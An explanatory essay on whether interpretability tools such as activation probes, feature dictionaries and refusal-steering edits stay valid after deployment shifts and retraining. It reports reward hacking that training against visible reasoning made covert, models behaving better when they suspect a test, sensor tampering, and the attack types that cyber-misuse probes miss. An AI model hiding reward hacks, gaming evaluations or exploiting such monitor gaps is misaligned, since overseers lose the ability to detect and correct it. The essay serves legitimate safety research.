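The Fermat test for whether n is prime picks a random number a smaller than n and checks whether aⁿ leaves the remainder a when divided by n. Primes pass for every a, and below 561 no other number does, so someone who had studied only those numbers could reasonably conclude that a number passes for every a because it is prime. But 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 also passes for every a, because subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. Composite numbers like this are called Carmichael numbers, and repeating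 the test with other values of a cannot distinguish them from primes.

ARC is concerned about an AI system that predicts sensor readings and chooses actions whose predicted readings look good. The readings might look good because people are safe and happy, or because the action tampers with the sensors. If both cases produce the same readings, new sensor data cannot distinguish them. ARC hopes a method could distinguish them using the predictor's internal activity.

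For primes, the Miller–Rabin test is such a method. It checks intermediate steps of a similar calculation. When divided by 561, 2²⁸⁰ leaves remainder 1 and 2¹⁴⁰ leaves remainder 67, so the square of 67 leaves remainder 1. If 561 were prime, only the remainders 1 and 560 could have this property, so 561 is composite. But mathematicians used the Fermat test for a long time before anyone found this improvement, and ARC knows of no automatic way to derive it from the Fermat test. A training process might similarly find a good predictor without finding any way to tell its mechanisms apart.

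When ARC published the post, its author knew of no clear example of two distinct mechanisms that no efficient method could distinguish. The author still put the chance at only about 20% that some precise version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. If no efficient method can distinguish the mechanisms in some predictor, studying its activations will not reveal which one produced a good reading, however well researchers understand the rest of the network. One remaining option would be to protect the sensors so well that tampering is harder than doing the task properly.

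## Evidence on whether explanations hold after deployment or retraining

After deployment, a model receives inputs that no researcher has studied, and its developer usually continues to train it. The new inputs may reveal that a description of the network was incomplete, and further training can make even a complete description wrong.

### What must be known before moving a finding

Medical researchers face the problem of new inputs when they use a drug trial in one city to predict the drug's effect in another. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when this is justified. They call a causal effect transportable if researchers can compute it for the new population from experiments on the old one and observations of the new one. To decide this, a researcher draws a causal diagram and marks every variable whose causal mechanism might differ between the two populations.

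In the simplest case, the populations differ only in how common some characteristic z is. Then

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

where P describes the old population and P* the new one. Suppose that patching a head flips the verb in 80% of plain sentences but in only 40% of sentences with an adverb before the verb. If 90% of the sentences in the study are plain, the average is 76%. If only 30% of users' sentences are plain, the formula predicts 52%. Nobody has to patch anything on users' text. It is enough to count the two kinds of sentence.

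The formula needs a measured effect for every kind of input that users send. If users send computer code and the study included none, reweighting can't supply the missing effect. The formula also requires z to cover everything that differs between the populations and changes the effect. Data alone won't confirm that it does, so researchers need the kind of outside knowledge that Haavelmo thought unavoidable. After retraining, they also have to remeasure the effects.

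### Probes on unfamiliar inputs

Google uses probes in user-facing versions of Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind these probes. The researchers trained most of their probes only on short prompts, then tested them on other kinds, including prompts padded with whole code repositories, up to about a million tokens long, and attacks that another model had disguised inside a story.

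| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, peak of a running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 14.2% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Probe chosen for further tests | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
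| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

The average fails on long prompts because the other tokens outweigh the harmful ones. If each of 50 harmful tokens scores 4 and every other token scores −1, the average for a 100-token prompt is 1.5, well above a threshold of zero, but the average for a 900,000-token prompt is almost exactly −1.

The linear probes in the first two rows learn their direction in the same way, but one averages the token scores and the other takes the peak. The direction therefore still picked out harmful tokens in very long prompts, but averaging diluted their scores. Taking the peak makes false alarms more likely in long prompts, because more ordinary tokens can score highly by accident. If each ordinary token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, false alarms occur in 0.01% of 100-token prompts and 59% of 900,000-token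 prompts. The peak-based linear probe also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

For further tests, Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise, a probe that averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. An attention probe trained directly on long prompts worked about as well, but took 22 times the computing resources to train. Neither approach helped much with disguised attacks. These attacks change what the prompt says, and a better way of combining scores can't fix a probe direction that doesn't respond to them.

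Reflection AI has built a probe for live use on its model Beam. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained the probe on over a million labelled passages from conversations in which a model uses tools. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. At that threshold, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages in held-out conversations, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text. They also replayed attacks that the security company Gray Swan had developed against Beam. They estimated that the probe reduced the attacks' success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%, counting an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it before the response ended.

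The results are strong, but the shift is milder than those in Google's tests. Gray Swan also supplied some of the material for the training conversations, and the attackers can't respond to the new probe in a replay.

A probe's threshold can fail on new data even when the probe still ranks inputs fairly well. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on XSTest, a set of harmful and harmless prompts that both contain alarming words (one harmless example is "How can I kill a Python process?"), then tested them on OR-Bench, whose prompts were written by other people. Across four models, the AUROC fell from 0.88–0.93 on XSTest to 0.67–0.84 on OR-Bench. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful OR-Bench prompts, because the probes gave the latter lower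 scores overall. At their default threshold, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless.

A classifier that saw only the text scored 0.73 on XSTest and 0.64 on OR-Bench. In the Llama model, the probe's lead over this classifier shrank from 0.18 to 0.03. The probe had evidently learned, in part, to detect wording that sounds harmful, which a researcher could have identified from the text alone.

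Some probes transfer to a new dataset. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes for multiple-choice answers on one exam and tested them on a harder one, GPQA. They reached 68% accuracy in DeepSeek-R1 and 51% in GPT-OSS, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four options. Further training on 19 GPQA questions barely improved accuracy, though so few questions could hardly have helped much.

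### Feature dictionaries on shifted data

A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary of directions from one collection of text, and activations on other text may vary most in directions that the dictionary covers poorly. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Google DeepMind report in which classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features did worse on unfamiliar data than classifiers that used the whole activation.

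Lim and colleagues measure the mismatch geometrically. They find the r directions along which the new activations are largest, find the r main directions of the dictionary, and write Π_new and Π_dict for the projections onto the two spaces. Their gap is

Δ = ‖Π_new − Π_dict‖

In a two-dimensional example, a dictionary has a single direction, and the new activations have a mean square of 9 along one axis and 1 along the other. The best direction leaves 1 unexplained, while a direction 30 degrees off leaves 9 sin² 30° + cos² 30° = 3, an excess loss of 2. Lim and colleagues prove that, in general, this kind of excess loss lies between two multiples of Δ².

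Their remedy rotates the dictionary onto the new directions, then refits the individual features to the new activations. It doesn't change the part of the autoencoder that decides which features are active. The method needs about 2,000 unlabelled activations and takes under three seconds on GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B.

The test for an explanation is to remove the 32 features that matter most for the model's prediction and measure how far the prediction's logit falls, on a normalised scale. The table shows results for GPT-2 on prompts designed to provoke false statements.

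| Dictionary | Gap Δ | Effect of removing the top features |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotated only | 0 | 0.44 |
| Refitted only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Rotated, then refitted | 1.59 | 0.96 |

Rotation eliminated the gap but made the explanation much worse. The gap is therefore a poor indicator of whether the features explain the output, even though it controls how much of the activation a dictionary of that size can capture. In Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, the full method raised the score only from 0.789 to 0.794.

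A higher score is also hard to interpret. A refitted dictionary reproduces more of the activation, so removing its features removes more of the activation and may itself create an unnatural state. Refitting also changes what each feature adds to the activation, so someone who had labelled a feature "nationality" on the old data would have to check that the label still fits. Lim and colleagues warn that features with identical activity may not have the same meaning.

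### Reading a model after further training

Tsatsos also tested the effect of retraining by applying the probes, which were trained on four base models, unchanged to two successors of each model. One successor was the developer's chat model, and the other was a distilled model that DeepSeek made by training the base model on 800,000 examples produced with its reasoning model R1. The table gives AUROC on XSTest, with the score of a probe trained on the successor itself in brackets.

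| Base model | Base | Distilled successor | Chat successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 (0.881) | 0.872 (0.899) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 (0.930) | 0.925 (0.948) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 (0.923) | 0.926 (0.951) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 (0.958) | 0.938 (0.948) |

The old probes performed almost as well as before, although a new probe did slightly better in all eight cases. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by an angle θ of 17 to 35 degrees. If each class were spread equally in every direction and turning were the only change, a probe would keep cos θ of the separation between the classes, or 82% to 86% in the distilled models. The probes kept 88% to 98%. A linear probe responds only to movement along its own direction, so some of the turn was probably in directions that don't affect its output.

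AUROC measures only how well a probe ranks prompts, so it stays the same if every score rises by the same amount, even though more prompts then cross the threshold. On the base models, the old probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with 38% to 68% on the distilled models. Anyone who reuses a probe after retraining should at least recalibrate its threshold.

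Tsatsos reviews earlier studies that found similar results for sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat version's predictive performance, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat version itself. The same approach worked poorly on Gemma v1 2B. A 2026 study by Andrey Galichin and colleagues found that old features stayed relevant in chat models but activated in different patterns.

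Pretraining can change a model's internal representations much more than fine-tuning does. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes matched to a model that was still training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps, and rotating the activations back recovered only about half of the lost performance. But in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), a probe trained at step 200,000 to predict whether a model would answer benchmark questions correctly still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the finished model. A probe of a different design fell from 0.67 to 0.56. The two papers probe for different things, and difficult questions may stay difficult throughout training, so the AUROC of 0.75 doesn't show that the internal representation stayed the same.

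Reading a value from a changed model also seems to be easier than writing one into it. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) has some success moving probes between models using unlabelled text. It covers only reading, because preliminary attempts to put translated activations or weights back into the target model failed criteria set in advance. This is probably because a probe works if one number is right, whereas later layers process everything in an inserted vector, including the errors. A probe that still works after an upgrade is therefore weak evidence that a patch or steering vector would too.

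### Steering edits and circuits after fine-tuning

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested an intervention directly. They took the direction d linked to refusing harmful requests and removed it from every weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W′ = W − ddᵀW

In two of the five models, they removed it only partly, by amounts that varied between layers. They then trained the edited models further using two standard methods: supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that a scoring model rates highly. About 0.1% of the example answers were refusals. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model refused.

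| Model | Original | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |

On average, the edit kept 31% of its effect through supervised fine-tuning and 98% through RLHF. The two runs used different data, so the difference may not come from the training method. RLHF also rewards only answers that the model itself writes, so a model that almost never refuses produces few refusals to reward.

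An edit that made answers shorter lasted better, keeping 73% of its effect on average through supervised fine-tuning. The effect stayed the same or grew in the three Llama models, fell to 29% of its original size in Qwen3-14B, and disappeared in SOLAR-10.7B. Few of the training examples discouraged short answers, so Glass and colleagues conclude that how well an edit survives depends on how strongly the training counteracts it.

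After fine-tuning, the models again refused most harmful requests, even though the edit to their weights was almost intact. Glass and colleagues measured how much of the removed component along d fine-tuning had restored, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all), and the average was 0.004. "Refusal depends on d" was a fair summary of how the original models responded to the edit, but the retrained models must refuse in some other way, which these measurements don't identify. Training had adapted to the intervention, as it did in the toy network whose developer kept adding 5 to a.

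The evidence on whether circuits survive fine-tuning is mixed. Tsatsos cites a 2024 study by Nikhil Prakash and colleagues of how a model tracks which object has which attribute. Fine-tuning left the same components doing the same job, but more strongly. In a 2026 study by Hoang Cuong Nguyen and colleagues, however, the way a model computes refusals depended on the post-training method, and some methods produced a distinct mechanism. Fine-tuning may tend to preserve circuits that don't need to change. But refusal is one of the behaviors post-training is meant to change, and people also want to monitor it.

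### When training acts on the signal

The edits that Glass and colleagues studied met only incidental opposition. The outcome differs when training rewards or penalises the signal that people use for monitoring. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example, and Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. To estimate the effects of training that acts directly on a model's written reasoning, Google checked an existing run of this kind for reward hacking, which means scoring well through a shortcut instead of doing the task.

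The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, hacking-related words in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so ordinary training is unlikely to explain the fall in mentions.

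If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks rose from 11 to 46, while open hacks fell from 89 to 80. A monitor that caught every open hack would have missed about four times as many hacks at the end as at the start. Someone who counted suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

This result concerns written reasoning, not activations, but it fits Lucas's argument more closely than most of the experiments on activations do. At first, a mention of a hack in the reasoning was a good indicator that the model was hacking, just as low unemployment once went with high inflation. Training then penalised the mentions, which changed the process that produced them. In Lucas's argument, such a change depends on households' expectations. A model in training can change without having any,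 because the penalty favours any change in the weights that removes the mentions, whether or not it also removes the hacks. One small run can't establish how large the effect usually is.

The same can happen to a probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tunes models to lower a probe's score for harmfulness or dishonesty. It warns that if the probe stays fixed, its score can fall while the behaviour persists, so it also tests probes that are trained further after each update to the model. Updating the probe resembles the economists' habit of refitting their equations every year. It keeps the probe current, but each update needs new examples of the behaviour, labelled independently of the probe.

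### Steering a model that suspects a test

Developers have also used steering to check whether a model behaves better in a safety test than it would in deployment, which may happen when the model detects that it is being tested. If researchers can find a direction that represents being tested, they can suppress it and run the test again.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model in 2025, describes an experiment on internal representations linked to recognising a test. The company's researchers suppressed these representations and compared the results with steering along randomly chosen ones. Some of the targeted interventions made misaligned behaviour more common.

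Comparing against random vectors is necessary because any large change to a model's activations can disturb its behavior. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs without steering, 3% with a random vector, and 8% when steering suppresses its suspicion that it is being tested. Then 5 of the 7 extra percentage points are specific to the chosen direction. But random vectors are a lenient control. Most directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have little effect on later layers, whereas researchers choose the targeted direction because it does affect them. A stricter control would use directions that change the model's answers just as much but are unrelated to testing.

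Even with a perfect control, the direction that encodes suspicion of a test might also help the model notice that a user is lying or that an email is fake. Suppressing it would then make the model less careful than it is in deployment, so the steered test would overstate how often the model misbehaves there.

In Pearl and Bareinboim's terms, the steered result transports to deployment only if the model's suspicion that it is being tested is the only relevant difference between the test and ordinary use, and if steering removes that suspicion without side effects. Probably neither condition holds exactly. If misbehaviour rises more under steering than under good controls, that is evidence that the model's good score depended partly on something the intervention removed. It is a reason to distrust the original score, but it doesn't establish how often the model misbehaves in deployment. No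 change under steering is weaker evidence still, because the researchers may have missed the relevant direction or a later layer may have compensated.

### How much reliability to expect

Neel Nanda, a co-author of the work on Gemini's probes, doubts that interpretability will ever provide highly reliable safeguards against systems far more capable than people. By high reliability, Nanda roughly means a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Current tools miss features and reconstruct activations with errors, and researchers have no ground truth to check their explanations against. Showing that a model contains a deceptive mechanism is also much easier than showing that it contains none. Nanda thinks methods that look only at inputs and outputs have equally serious flaws, so his argument doesn't favor them.

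Even in theory, showing with 95% confidence that a safeguard fails less than once in 1,000 attempts requires about 3,000 independent tests with no failures. The tests must also be drawn from the situations that will arise in use, which developers can't guarantee.

Nanda still wants interpretability as one layer among several. Probes use little enough compute to run on everything, and they can pass doubtful cases to a slower check. Kramár and colleagues found that sending 8% of cases to a language model gave fewer errors than using either the probe or the language model alone. The benefit depends on whether the two make different mistakes. Their chosen probe missed 26.3% of multi-turn attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.5%. If the misses were independent, about 3.5% of attacks would get past both, but if the probe also missed every attack that the language model missed, 13.5% would.

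The more optimistic view is that a deceptive model could write whatever its overseers want to read, but faking the computation that produces the text would be much harder. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2025 that interpretability could therefore become a dependable way to find problems in advanced models, and he set a company goal of reliably detecting most such problems by 2027.

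The evidence on retraining gives this view some support. Probes for harmful requests survived distillation on 800,000 examples, in training that did not target them. But the advantage of looking inside a model shrinks once developers train against what they find there. Reliable detection of most problems would fall well short of 99.9%, so the two positions overlap more than they seem to. Nanda doesn't feel able to predict the results of research done by large numbers of advanced AI systems, and makes one large exception for it.

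### What a claim about deployment should state

The claim "direction d controls refusal" is too vague to be true or false of a deployed model. A usable claim states the inputs, interventions and model version it covers, and the checks that support it.

Besides the source of the prompts, a description of the inputs should include their length, number of turns and mix of topics, all of which changed the results above. It should also include a detector's threshold and the data used to set it. If the people making the claim know how users' inputs differ from the study's, they can reweight their results. They should also list any kinds of input missing from the study.

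Researchers should specify where they intervene and over what range of strengths. A probe's accuracy is evidence that a property can be read from the model's activations, but not that it can be changed there. For steering, researchers should specify whether they claim only that the behaviour changes or also that they have found how the model normally produces it.

The version means the exact weights, including any later fine-tuning. Measurements should be repeated after each update, because neither the angle between old and new directions nor the survival of an edit in the weights predicted whether behaviour would hold. If training acted on the signal itself, the claim should include that fact and be confirmed with a measure that was not used in training.

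At least one of the checks should be able to disprove the claim. For a probe, that might be a classifier given only the text and tested on data from another source. For steering, it might be a comparison with unrelated directions that have equally large effects on the output.

For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one of the models that Glass and colleagues edited, the claim would read roughly as follows. Removing d from all the weights that write to the residual stream cut refusals from 97% to 8% on 100 harmful requests, with a language model judging the answers. After 1,024 steps of supervised fine-tuning on general instructions, the refusal rate was 63%. The claim doesn't cover other fine-tuning data, and anyone who trains the model further should run the 100 requests again.
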